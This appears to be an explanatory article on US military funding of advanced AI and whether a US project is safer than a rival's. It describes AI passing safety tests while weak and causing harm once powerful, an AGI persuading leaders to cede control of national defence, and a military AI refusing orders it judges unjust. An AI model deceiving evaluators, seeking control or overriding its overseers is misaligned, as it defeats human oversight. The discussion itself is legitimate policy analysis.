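# US military funding of advanced AI, and whether a US military project is safer than a hostile state's

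## What is being compared, and what do the terms mean?

US military involvement in advanced artificial intelligence (AI) ranges from university grants to proposals for a national project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Since at least 2000, people who expect machines to match or exceed human intelligence have argued over whether that involvement makes the arrival of such machines safer. Supporters usually argue that advanced AI is coming whatever any single country does, so it is better for the US military to build it first than for a hostile state's military to do so. In current versions of the argument, the hostile state is nearly always China. Opponents reply that military secrecy and a hurried race make a disaster or an abuse of power more likely, whoever wins.

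Official bodies now make the case too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire human-level AI from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In *Pentagon Launches New GenAI.mil Platform*, Perez quotes a similar statement by Emil Michael, who runs research and engineering at the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War): "There is no prize for second place in the global race for AI dominance." But the commission wanted a state project to build a new kind of AI, and Michael was announcing that military staff could use a Google product at their desks.

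### Strong AI, AGI and superintelligence

"Strong AI" is an older name for a machine with general intelligence at or above the human level. Philosophers also use the term, in a different sense, for a machine with a real mind. Most researchers now say artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field.

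Researchers disagree about what counts as AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the threshold at the abilities of a well-educated adult and proposes testing AI systems with the cognitive tests psychologists give to people. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) separates weak AGI, which performs at the average human level, from full AGI, which does roughly all human intellectual tasks at expert level or better without help. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects most such definitions, arguing that human cognition is not really general and that a definition barely counts as one if nobody can measure it. It favors measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

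A government that sets out to acquire AGI first has no agreed way to tell when it has succeeded. Authors also tend to differ on what the target is. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a widely discussed paper on AI and national security, describes the commission's AGI proposal as a project to build superintelligence. *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026), an article from Marine Corps University Press, defines AGI and superintelligence as the same thing. Zweibelson's definition therefore implies that the military advantages of superintelligence arrive as soon as a laboratory reaches human-level AI. This skips the step from human-level AI to superintelligence, which is the step that most needs an argument.

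On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order, reprinted in full in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the same legal meaning as the old one. *What’s In A Name?* (2026), a note by the law firm Arnold & Porter, adds that the order changes no statute but starts work on a new definition for Congress to consider. In November the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. Its existing programmes continue, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The new name is not evidence that the office is building a superintelligence.

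### Alignment and loss of control

Alignment is the match between an AI's goals and the goals its makers intended. Developers train a modern AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs look right, rather than writing it rule by rule, and Zweibelson notes that no engineer can trace a particular decision back to particular numbers. A misaligned model, meaning one whose goals differ from the intended ones, can therefore still pass its tests.

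Loss of control means that an AI acts against its makers' wishes and they can no longer correct or stop it. Published definitions differ on whether the loss must be hard to reverse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), uses a broader definition, in which humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that the European wording does not imply a permanent loss. If an army could not shut down a cyberweapon for a week and then recovered it cheaply, it would have lost control under the European definition but not under the *International AI Safety Report*'s.

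Misalignment makes loss of control more likely but does not guarantee it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a system would also need considerable capabilities, including the ability to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans. Humans can also lose control without a misaligned AI. Hendrycks and colleagues describe armed forces that hand one decision after another to automated systems, each time for a sensible reason, because they would otherwise lose to a force that uses such systems. Eventually humans cannot take the decisions back without leaving the country vulnerable.

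### Two meanings of "unfriendly"

In the early 2000s, writers on the subject called a misaligned AI "unfriendly". The word is confusing in a military argument, because to a soldier an unfriendly system is one that belongs to the enemy. An AI that is hostile in that sense obeys a state hostile to the United States and works as its makers intended, to the detriment of Americans. A misaligned AI that has escaped control doesn't obey anyone, including the military that funded it.

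Zweibelson attributes both fears to AI "doomers", who expect either that an authoritarian regime will win the race and turn AGI on the world, or that AGI itself will enslave or destroy humanity. Beating an authoritarian regime to AGI may protect Americans from that regime's AI, but it doesn't protect them from an AI that ignores its owners, and it may make such an AI more likely if the hurry reduces testing.

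Combining the question of who builds the AI with the question of whether it stays under control gives four cases.

| | The builder keeps control | The builder loses control |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States builds it** | US officials decide how to use it. They may misuse it, and rivals may attack to prevent it. | The AI obeys nobody. Everyone is in danger, Americans included. |
| **A hostile state builds it** | That state's leaders decide how to use it. This is the outcome that supporters of a US project want to prevent. | The AI obeys nobody. Everyone is in danger, the hostile state included. |

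The builder's identity makes a large difference when control holds and very little once control is gone. A little algebra makes the point exact. Let *p* be the probability that the builder loses control, and assume for the moment that it is the same for both countries. Let *U* be the value of a controlled American AI, *R* the value of a controlled rival AI, and *L* the value of the outcome after loss of control. The expected value is then (1 − *p*)*U* + *pL* if the United States builds the AI and (1 − *p*)*R* + *pL* if the rival does. The difference between them is

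(1 − *p*)(*U* − *R*).

The catastrophe term *L* cancels out. The whole gap between American and rival control is at stake in the race if *p* is zero, half of it if *p* is 0.5, and a tenth if *p* is 0.9. People who worry most about a Chinese victory are therefore implicitly confident that China could control the AI it built.

Assuming an equal *p* favors neither side, but a more careful builder would have a lower *p*. Who builds the AI would then matter for a reason other than nationality, and a rushed American project could even be the worse option. The algebra also doesn't determine how good *U* is. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) warns that a superintelligence under perfect control could still concentrate enough power to destroy the liberal democracy it was meant to defend. From Beijing's perspective, the values of *U* and *R* are swapped. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that any state that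 builds a highly capable AI threatens its peers if it keeps control of the AI and threatens all states if it loses control. They expect rivals to consider sabotage in either case.

Real events might move from one box of the table to another. Zweibelson opens his article with a fictional scenario in which an American AGI persuades US leaders in 2030 that only it can stop a Chinese attack. The leaders give it command of the country's defences, the Chinese AGI treats this as a near-certain threat, and the two systems destroy each other along with most advanced technology. The scenario isn't evidence, but it illustrates how fear of a hostile AI could lead a government to give up control of its own.

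### Four degrees of military involvement

"Military funding" covers arrangements that have little in common. A research grant gives the funder the least control. A defence agency pays a university or company to study a problem, and the researchers run the work and often publish the results. The agency influences the research mostly by choosing the topics.

The Pentagon is a customer for commercial AI models. Task & Purpose's *The Pentagon is throwing $200 million at 'Grok for Government'* reported that in July 2025 the Pentagon announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, all of them frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable models. A model's weights are the numbers that make up the trained AI, and anyone who copies them has the system. A developer that sells access to a model normally keeps the weights, so its customers can use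 the model without having a copy of it.

Direction begins when officials can use law or contract terms to shape what a private developer does. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is a mild example. It gives the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency inside the Pentagon, a role alongside civilian departments in the secure deployment of frontier models. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order encourages developers to give the government access to a model 30 days before its release, down from 90 in earlier drafts. The scheme is voluntary, although heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* describes the companies as "voluntold" and reports that the NSA will use a secret benchmark to decide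 which models count as frontier. Direction can also take far harsher forms. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require firms to put government orders first, and in Zweibelson's scenario the government seizes OpenAI under emergency powers.

A centralised project would go furthest, merging or replacing the competing private developers in a single national programme. Hendrycks and colleagues, who oppose the idea, picture a compound in the US desert, with chips diverted under the Defense Production Act and a staff of leading researchers, many of whom would have to be Chinese nationals. The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, links the data and supercomputers of the national laboratories for scientific research, according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Launches Genesis Mission*. The energy secretary compared it to the Manhattan Project, but it does not take over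 the frontier developers.

An argument for or against one of these arrangements often doesn't apply to another. The fear that China will reach AGI first may support a centralised project, or a law that speeds up private developers. It is a weak reason to buy chatbots for office work, because the purchase does little to change who trains the most capable model. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a desert compound would be visible to satellites and open to attack, which is a serious problem for a centralised project but irrelevant to a grant for a university laboratory. If the Pentagon uses commercial models for years without an accident, that will be only weak evidence that a secret programme training a much more capable model is safe.

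### Why being first might matter

The case for racing depends on the idea that a small lead could become an overwhelming one. An AI that can do the work of AI researchers can help design its successor, which can do the same work faster. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if research sped up only tenfold overall, a decade of progress would fit into a year, and a rival six months behind would trail by five years' worth of progress at the old pace. The leader might then gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overrule every other state. A cyberweapon that wrecked a rival's infrastructure would leave its missiles in place, so the leader would also have to defeat the rival's nuclear deterrent, perhaps by locating its submarines and mobile launchers or by intercepting its missiles. Hendrycks and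 colleagues treat these as possibilities but do not show that AI could achieve them.

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that an advantage would be decisive only if capabilities rose extremely fast, and that a builder is most likely to lose control when they rise that fast. In the terms used above, the conditions that make *U* − *R* large also raise *p*.

By late 2026 AI systems were strong in some of the relevant skills. In August, Fist, Khan and colleagues wrote in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI was superhuman at many aspects of software development and cybersecurity, with capabilities doubling every seven months in software and every five in cybersecurity. If those rates held for a year, software capabilities would grow roughly threefold and cybersecurity capabilities fivefold. They also found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but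 thought it less clear how much that would accelerate AI capabilities. In February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had concluded that current systems showed early signs of the capabilities relevant to loss of control, though not at levels that would enable it. At a doubling every five months, cyber capability would have grown more than threefold between that report and November, so the report's conclusion may already be out of date, at least for hacking.

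## How does the argument for a US military project run?

The argument that a US military project would be safer than a hostile state's is older than the AI systems it now concerns, but it came decades after the first warnings about a military race to superintelligence. Muehlhauser (2012) dates the idea of such a race to 1966, when Dennis Feltham Jones published *Colossus*. In the novel, the United States and the Soviet Union compete to build superintelligent computers, and one machine improves itself until it controls the planet.

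### From a mailing list to West Point

In September 2000, J. R. Molloy wrote on the Extropians list, an email forum for people who expected technology to transform human life, that the public had no need to fund AI because the US military was already spending millions on it. Poley (2000), in *Why would AI want to be friendly?*, replied that this "could be a nightmare". He asked what would happen if machines that learned better than humans were only a decade away, cost a few billion dollars, which armed forces could easily find, and were then put to work on military science around the clock.

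Samantha Atkins doubted the timing in *Why would AI want to be friendly?* (Atkins, 2000). She wrote that computers would need a new physical basis to match the brain, and that the software would not "magically come together". She thought this would take at least two decades, but partly withdrew that estimate because, in the previous six months, the consensus date for basic molecular assemblers had moved from more than 20 years away to about 12.

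Neither reply addresses whether an American military AI might be better than a foreign one. Molloy wasn't worried either way. In a later message, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky' whopper*, he cheerfully pointed out that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was funding the Golem Project at Brandeis University. He guessed that the visible work was only a small part of the total.

Two years later a researcher with DARPA funding joined a similar list, called SL4. Reed (2002), in *[JOIN] Stephen Reed*, described how his employer, Cycorp, was trying to build a real AI from a store of common-sense facts and a logical language, partly through DARPA projects. Reed thought a researcher could build a safe AI for the military. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to him from the Singularity Institute, which worked on "Friendly AI", meaning AI that would remain good for humans as it grew more powerful. Yudkowsky (2002),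 in *Military Friendly AI*, admitted that he would have liked to call military development too dangerous to consider, but his theory didn't support that. He thought an AI could advise a commander or even control a weapon without moral damage, as long as its programmers were honest with it.

Yudkowsky worried about how commanders would respond if a military AI refused to fight a war it judged unjust. He would have celebrated the refusal as a milestone, but he expected a military project to treat it as a fault and override or alter the AI, damaging the part of the system that corrects its own moral mistakes. He allowed that a company could do the same harm. His objection assumes that AI matures morally like a child, and it is far from clear that modern models do. But a version of the problem remains without that assumption, because an officer and a safety researcher could disagree about whether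 such a refusal meant the system had failed.

In a footnote to "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers described a discussion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever better successors. They discussed whether the US government might try to prevent the creation of such AI because of the risks. The consensus was that it would not, since prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. Chalmers added that, by this reasoning, superhuman AI would be risky for the US government, but Chinese superhuman AI would be far riskier. He thought an arms race might follow. Brian Tomasik quotes the footnote in full in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013).

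The West Point discussion is the closest thing the argument has to a founding text, but it is narrower than later uses suggest. The cadets argued only against banning AI, so a government that left private laboratories alone would also have satisfied them. They also treated foreign progress as independent of American progress, which weakens their case if the foreign power depends on copying American work.

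### From refusing a ban to building the machine

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, made a similar case at greater length in *Accelerating AI* (2010). He was answering Bill Joy, the former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, who wanted scientists to abandon research that could lead to strong AI. McGinnis argued that if the United States gave up the technology, rogue nations would have a greater incentive to develop it. He thought a treaty was hopeless because nobody could verify compliance. He wrote that a nuclear bomb needs heavy infrastructure, whereas AI research "can be done in a garage".

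McGinnis's remedy, however, was for the government to fund friendly AI the way the National Institutes of Health fund medicine, rather than through a military project. Panels of scientists would choose proposals that would advance AI and include safeguards, and the programme would start small and grow if it worked. The armed forces would also go on developing robotic weapons, which McGinnis thought might save lives because an army that risks only robots is freer to use non-lethal force. If competition eventually led to military use of strong AI, he expected the United States to have powerful incentives to restrain it.

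Tomasik accepted much of what supporters of a military project believe but drew the opposite conclusion. He thought it unlikely that powerful militaries would leave AI in private hands forever, and expected the US military to confiscate the work from Google or Facebook unless it was already secretly ahead. But he argued that hostile countries are tempted to skimp on safety and to design AI as a weapon. He therefore looked for ways to reduce hostility, such as better treaty verification, more trade and less nationalism. He observed that if neither Americans nor Chinese cared which government won, there would be no point in racing. In the previous section's notation, this is the case where *U* equals *R*.

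Tomasik also reported evidence against his own side. Ted Greenwood had concluded in 1986 that no arms control agreement had ever stopped a technological change that the United States wanted and was able to pursue. Tomasik conceded that a race between governments could be safer than one among a dozen private developers, who might be unable to coordinate. A friend had warned him that publicity might make governments start racing sooner, but he published anyway, partly because films had already made the idea of super-powerful AI familiar.

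*Strong Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (Stewart 2015) predicts that states will race for strong AI. Jonas Stewart, a State Department official, wrote it while studying at the Naval War College, and the paper states that the views are only his own. He worried that designers in a hurry would give their systems drives such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources. He also noted that a Pentagon rule requiring human participation in decisions to use lethal force could leave American weapons slower than their opponents'. He recommended an international treaty, citing the agreements against chemical weapons that began in 1925, whereas the West Point reasoning would favour dropping the rule.

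Until the mid-2010s, people who took the foreign threat seriously were still proposing grants, treaties and regulation. The full case for a government project came in 2024 in *The Project*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at an AI company. He predicted that Washington would become alarmed around 2026 or 2027 and have an AGI project running by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure location, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. He expected something short of outright nationalisation, in which the leading developers might merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) and work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

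In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program", and by March 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, was calling the global AI race the "new Manhattan Project". Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025) reports both statements and the reply from Hendrycks and colleagues, who wrote that the commission's plan "assumes that rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide".

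Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, now makes the case from inside the White House. When he became head of its "Super Intelligence Force" in October 2026, he told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) also reports his view that coming second increases the dangers from America's adversaries and coming first makes it easier to deal with them. A few days earlier, he had told CNBC that he opposed a pause because other countries would carry on while the United States backed away, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. His argument is very close to the one the cadets made in 2010. Like them, he gives a reason to keep going but doesn't say that the military should build the technology. Financial Express points out that his task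 force coordinates policy and does no AI research of its own.

### The six premises

Few of these writers set out every step. A complete version of the argument would need six premises:

1. Someone will build human-level or superhuman AI soon, whatever the United States does.
2. A hostile state could be the first to build it.
3. Whoever builds it can keep it under control.
4. A hostile state would use it worse than the United States would.
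5. A military project makes it more likely that the United States gets there first.
6. The project does so without adding more danger than it removes.

If all six hold, the United States has a good reason to start a military project.

Premise 1 would be false if the technology were still many decades away, or if the few organisations able to build it could agree to stop. Forecasts have varied widely. McGinnis cited an estimate that computer hardware would match the human brain between 2025 and 2030. Stewart cited both the inventor Ray Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion of 50 to 100 years. Even if the rest of the premise is true, "whatever the United States does" could be false. Aschenbrenner himself warns that China can steal the research and model weights of American companies. If he is right, American progress is one of the main ways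 China could obtain advanced AI, so an American slowdown would slow China too, not only hand the lead to someone else. This doesn't refute the cadets, because a capable rival could still continue alone.

A low cost of building AI also supports premise 1 but weakens premise 5, and a high cost does the reverse. If AI can be built in a garage, as McGinnis thought, somebody will almost certainly build it and nobody can police it, but a giant military project would gain little from its size. Aschenbrenner expects computing clusters that cost hundreds of billions of dollars and only two or three leading developers. Government money would then matter a great deal, but so few developers, with such large facilities, would also be easier to watch and to bargain with. A supporter therefore can't consistently combine McGinnis's reason for thinking AI unstoppable with Aschenbrenner's reason for wanting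 the state to build it.

Premise 2 fails if no hostile state has the chips, the researchers and the wish to build superintelligence first. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that Clayton named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as countries to stay ahead of because they have significant technical capabilities in AI. But a country can have such capabilities, and do a great deal of damage with second-rate or stolen AI, without being able to build superintelligence before the United States. Because the premise uses the word "could", even a 5 percent chance that a hostile state wins would make it true, but that would justify much less risk than a 50 percent chance.

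McGinnis was confident in premise 3 because he thought an AI was more likely to be indifferent to human welfare than malevolent, and that programmers could correct indifference by telling the system to weigh human values. Developers no longer build AI that way, so his reason now gives the premise little support. The premise is false if the available methods of control stop working at the level of capability that would make AI decisive. Shulman (2011) described one way this might happen, in which an AI behaves well during safety tests, while it is weak, and causes great harm once it becomes powerful. He thought that careful, centralised work with plenty of time would very probably avoid such dangers, but that an arms race might not leave the time. Premise 3 has to hold for a project that is racing a rival, so evidence that researchers can control an AI when they have plenty of time supports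 it only partially.

Premise 4 seems the safest to many Americans. McGinnis supported it by arguing that the United States gains more than other countries from global peace, so it has more reason to pay for keeping the peace. But an AI that gave its owner overwhelming power might change those interests, because a country that can overrule the others depends less on their goodwill. The premise is false if American leaders would abuse such power as badly as their rivals. It also needs to specify who suffers from the abuse. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay aimed at Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that Beijing might use AI to tighten its hold on its own population, but asks why the United States should fear this unless China is also aggressive abroad. People who care about Chinese citizens have a reason to, but the Pentagon usually justifies its budget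 requests by citing threats to Americans.

History partly supports premise 5. Tomasik cites the Manhattan Project, the Space Race and ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, as evidence that the US government can make breakthroughs when it tries hard. He also quotes Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, who wrote that governments that become serious about superhuman AI will probably have more resources than any company. But a well-resourced government can still move slowly. Aschenbrenner recalls that the physicist Enrico Fermi at first received only $6,000 for his work on the chain reaction, after months of waiting, and that the American uranium committee ignored a British report on the feasibility of a bomb for much of 1941. Premise 5 would be false if secrecy, vetting and procurement slowed the project more than public money sped it up, or if announcing the project led a rival to sabotage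 it or begin a serious project of its own.

Objections to premise 6 are nearly as old as the argument. Shulman pointed out that an accidental disaster would threaten all of humanity, while the benefits of being first would go mainly to the winner. Each competitor therefore has a reason to accept more risk than would be good for everyone together. The race models address how much more. *Snowdenizing UFAI*, written after Edward Snowden's leaks from the NSA, predicts that a secret defence project would ignore and suppress staff who warned that its AI was unsafe. It proposes that AI researchers pledge in advance to expose dangerous work. One reader replied in the comments that agencies would hire people who had not signed, and so end up with fewer employees who cared about safety. Another thought the prediction too gloomy. He argued that people take care over things that could kill them, as the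 Manhattan Project's scientists did when they checked whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. He still feared that an AI's developers would check less carefully whether it was safe for people outside their own group.

Clayton answers that a country can have both speed and safety. In his CNBC interview he compared AI with aviation, where the government "promoted both aviation and safety at the same time". Aviation did become very safe, but largely because investigators studied crashes and manufacturers changed their designs. The comparison works for AI failures that leave time to investigate and repair, but it applies poorly to an irreversible loss of control, which is the kind of failure premise 6 concerns.

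### What Aschenbrenner defends and what he takes for granted

Aschenbrenner argues mostly for premise 5, and especially about theft. He argues that private companies cannot withstand the full force of Chinese espionage on their own. They would need help from the intelligence agencies to vet and monitor staff, and physical protection for their data centres that only a government can provide. In some sense, he says, security alone makes the project necessary. He adds that a single national effort could pool the best scientists and all the available chips.

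Aschenbrenner also defends part of premise 6. He argues that competing companies may race through the most dangerous period because each fears that another will go ahead, whereas a merged project with a clear lead could use some of that lead to work on safety. But in his own example, officials see warning signs in their alignment tests and are considering delaying the next training run by three months when they learn from intelligence that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. The project then faces the same pressure as the companies it replaced. He admits that he is "not confident that a government project would be competent" in such a crisis.

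For premise 4, he mainly argues, at length, that elected governments, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders are safer custodians than a chief executive who might be able to overthrow the state. This supports giving control to the US government rather than a private company, but he mostly treats it as obvious that the US government is also preferable to China's. He treats premise 2 similarly, remarking that the Chinese Communist Party will probably have launched "a formidable AGI effort" by then. For premise 1 he relies on trends in computing and on earlier chapters of the series. He doesn't assume premise 3 outright, since he describes control of superintelligent systems as an unsolved problem, but his claim that the project would be a better place to work on it gives no reason to expect success.

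He compares a US military project throughout with superintelligence built by startups, and against that alternative his case is serious, particularly on security. He gives much less space to not racing. He says regulation would be too slow, and he presents an international agreement mainly as something the United States would offer from a position of strength. Other countries would give up their own superintelligence projects in return for a share of the peaceful benefits. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt this step because it requires rivals to wait while the United States acquires the means to dominate them.

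Aschenbrenner would reply that his main claim is a prediction that the government will take over whether anyone likes it or not, and that the open question is whether it will do so competently and early enough. Showing that a premise is false would not refute the prediction, since governments often act on bad arguments, but it would bear on whether officials should welcome the project or try to prevent it. By October 2026 part of the forecast had come true, because advanced AI had become a national security matter run from the White House. But a coordinating task force falls far short of the merged laboratory in a secure location that he predicts by 2028.

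### The civilian version

Leaders of AI companies use most of the same premises to reach a different conclusion. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Congress in June 2025 that far more advanced AI systems could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027. According to IT Brew's *Anthropic co-founder makes case for proliferation of AI systems* (2025), he said that "AI built in democracies will lead to better technology for all of humanity". He added that the United States could win the race but had to "get safety right". His main proposal was to strengthen the export controls that keep advanced chips out of China.

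Clark's argument depends on premises 1 to 4. If no one were about to build powerful AI, or no hostile state could build it first, there would be little urgency about keeping chips from China. If builders could not control their AI, the values of their society would hardly matter. If a hostile state would use AI no worse than a democracy would, democracies would have no special claim to lead. The argument does not depend on premise 5. If a military project would be slow and badly run, Clark's position would be stronger, because under it private companies would build the AI. He relies instead on the claim that American companies, protected by export controls, will stay ahead without a government takeover. Aschenbrenner's evidence about weak security challenges that claim.

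The civilian version also needs a form of premise 6, that a race led by companies will not create more danger than it prevents. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* accuses Amodei of overlooking the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another and prompt it to arm. Export controls could have that effect as easily as a military laboratory could. The companies' interests are another reason for caution. Semafor reports that OpenAI warned the Trump administration in a letter that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could use any data they liked while American companies lost the right to train on copyrighted material. OpenAI may sincerely fear a Chinese victory, but its warning also supported a rule that would save it money.

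A "civilian" approach can still involve the armed forces and intelligence agencies. IT Brew reports that Clark urged the government to deploy AI faster, "especially within the intelligence community", and to invest in its capacity to test the security of AI systems. Under his approach, the agencies use the most capable models and check them for danger, while the companies train the models and keep the weights.

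## How much of advanced AI does military money pay for?

Military money paid for much of the early research in AI, but private companies fund nearly all of the work that produces today's most capable models. The Pentagon still sponsors university research, buys a growing amount of commercial AI, and wants to spend far more on autonomous weapons. None of its publicly known programmes is an attempt to build AGI. A secret one is possible, but training a frontier model takes so many chips and so much electricity that a large project would be hard to hide.

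### From patron to customer

In 1963 DARPA, then called ARPA, gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $2.2 million for Project MAC, a computing project that included the university's AI group. It went on to provide about $3 million a year, and it also funded AI laboratories at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, with few conditions on how any of them used the money. The grants trained many of the field's first researchers and helped to develop time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. From 1969 Congress pressed the Pentagon to fund only research with a direct military use, and by the mid-1970s funding with so few conditions had ended.

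DARPA tried again in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years. Its managers hoped to reach machine intelligence by building military products, including a self-driving land vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. The program produced prototypes and useful advances in parallel computing, but nothing close to general intelligence. Swarthmore College's *Military Funding*, a short student essay, argues that it fell short because DARPA paid for particular applications before anyone had done the general research behind them.

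In 1988 DARPA proposed to spend $390 million over eight years on neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units that learn from examples. According to the same essay, the agency had chosen seven military uses, all involving complex sonar, radar or infrared sensors. It hoped to have a system as intelligent as a bee within five years. "Bees are pretty smart compared to smart weapons," said its deputy director, Craig Fields. DARPA had not met that goal by 1993. But every current frontier model is a neural network, so the agency had backed the right technology about 25 years before there was enough data and computing power to make it work well.

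In 2008, DARPA began the SyNAPSE programme to build electronics that work like a mammal's brain. It spent roughly $100 million on the programme, mostly through IBM and HRL Laboratories. In 2014 IBM unveiled the resulting TrueNorth chip, which had a million artificial neurons and ran on less than a tenth of a watt. However, the companies that now lead in AI continued to train their models on graphics chips.

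These programmes are mixed evidence for the premise that a military project would get the United States to AGI sooner. DARPA paid for ambitious AI research when few others would, and some of that research proved very important. But DARPA was badly wrong about dates, and others usually turned the research into working products. Benson Pham gives a more favourable account in the Alexander Hamilton Society's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, crediting DARPA's portfolio with the internet, GPS and stealth aircraft. He reports that about 70 percent of its programmes now involve AI, machine learning or autonomy. He also notes that DARPA has no laboratories of its own, and that its managers serve for three to five years and award contracts to universities and companies. DARPA was a funder even at its most ambitious, so its record is weak evidence of how well the Pentagon would run a merged national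 laboratory.

### What the Pentagon asks researchers for

Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, studied what the Pentagon asks for when it offers money to academics. They downloaded 46,175 calls for proposals from the federal government's grants database and kept the 9,292 from the Pentagon. Removing files that were not PDFs left 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023. To help decide what to read closely, they made the documents searchable, grouped calls with nearly identical titles so that they could follow a programme from year to year, and used a statistical model to sort the text into 40 topics. They did not count how many calls had military aims, and they describe their analysis as indicative.

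Their main finding concerns "basic research", which the Pentagon defines as study without specific applications in mind. A 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship quotes that definition and invites "blue sky" proposals, but requires the work to relate to long-term national security needs. It also mentions future brain-machine interfaces that would connect soldiers to AI agents. In another programme, the Army Research Office invited historically Black colleges to study laser sensing and suggested artillery targeting as a use. Widder and colleagues argue that researchers learn from such calls to describe their work in military terms, while the label "basic" lets them think of it as unconnected to war.

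A call for proposals states only what officials hope to fund. A mathematician can mention a battlefield use in her proposal and then prove the theorem she already planned to prove. The study acknowledges that contracts would be better evidence. Still, a university that depends on military money can't easily ignore what the funder wants, and the study reports that Carnegie Mellon receives 42 percent of its research funding from the Pentagon.

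AGI does come up in a 2023 call for the same faculty fellowship, which suggested that neuroscience might help researchers "make giant steps towards general AI". But this was one hope in a programme that also covers materials science and quantum computing. DARPA's battlefield calls were much more specific. In 2010, its Mind's Eye programme sought a camera for unmanned vehicles that could recognise actions and predict the next one, for example that a boy carrying a box towards a soldier would hand it over. In 2022, DARPA sought software that would learn new concepts from an analyst while they examined images and video together.

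The Pentagon was also slow to see the value of the method that produced the frontier models. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* reports that until about 2020, officials considered deep learning, the training of large neural networks, unsuitable for military problems. In funding calls from 2017 and 2018, they criticized its "crippling fragility", and in several they told applicants not to use it. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. If the Pentagon had been the main funder of AI in those years, it might well have held back the most productive line of research. But the worry about fragility was reasonable for weapons, because a system that fails in unfamiliar conditions can kill the wrong people.

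After 2020 the calls presented AI as inevitable. Widder and colleagues describe how officials repeatedly praised a technique's success, then named one remaining problem that more research would solve. They criticise a 2021 call for predicting, without a source, that autonomous systems would carry out many cyber tasks within ten years. The criticism was fair, but the prediction has held up well, given the cyber skills that Fist and colleagues reported in August 2026. A 2020 call for social science research was more candid about the reasoning, describing the world as in a race to develop AI "regardless of whether possessing AI capabilities equates with power".

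University research is a small part of the military research budget. In 2022, less than a tenth of the Pentagon's research and development spending went to basic and applied research combined, and basic research received about a third as much as applied. Most of the rest went to developing, testing and upgrading equipment.

### Buying models

The Pentagon's best-known AI contracts pay for access to models that companies have already decided to build. The four awards of July 2025 were worth at most $800 million in total. *An early look at the Pentagon’s plan to deliver AI at scale* (Vincent 2025) reports that in December 2025 Emil Michael described a plan to supply commercial AI directly to military users for both office work and warfare. The Pentagon later arranged to use products from eight companies for classified work: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection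 and SpaceX. The companies agreed to "lawful operational use" of their technology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*.

A sale helps pay for a developer's next model, so buying AI and creating it aren't entirely separate, but the amounts are small for the sellers. Pham cites a projection that OpenAI alone would spend $115 billion between 2024 and 2029, and the company's growth since then has probably made that figure too low. A single $200 million award would cover less than 0.2 percent of the projected spending.

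### Money for drones

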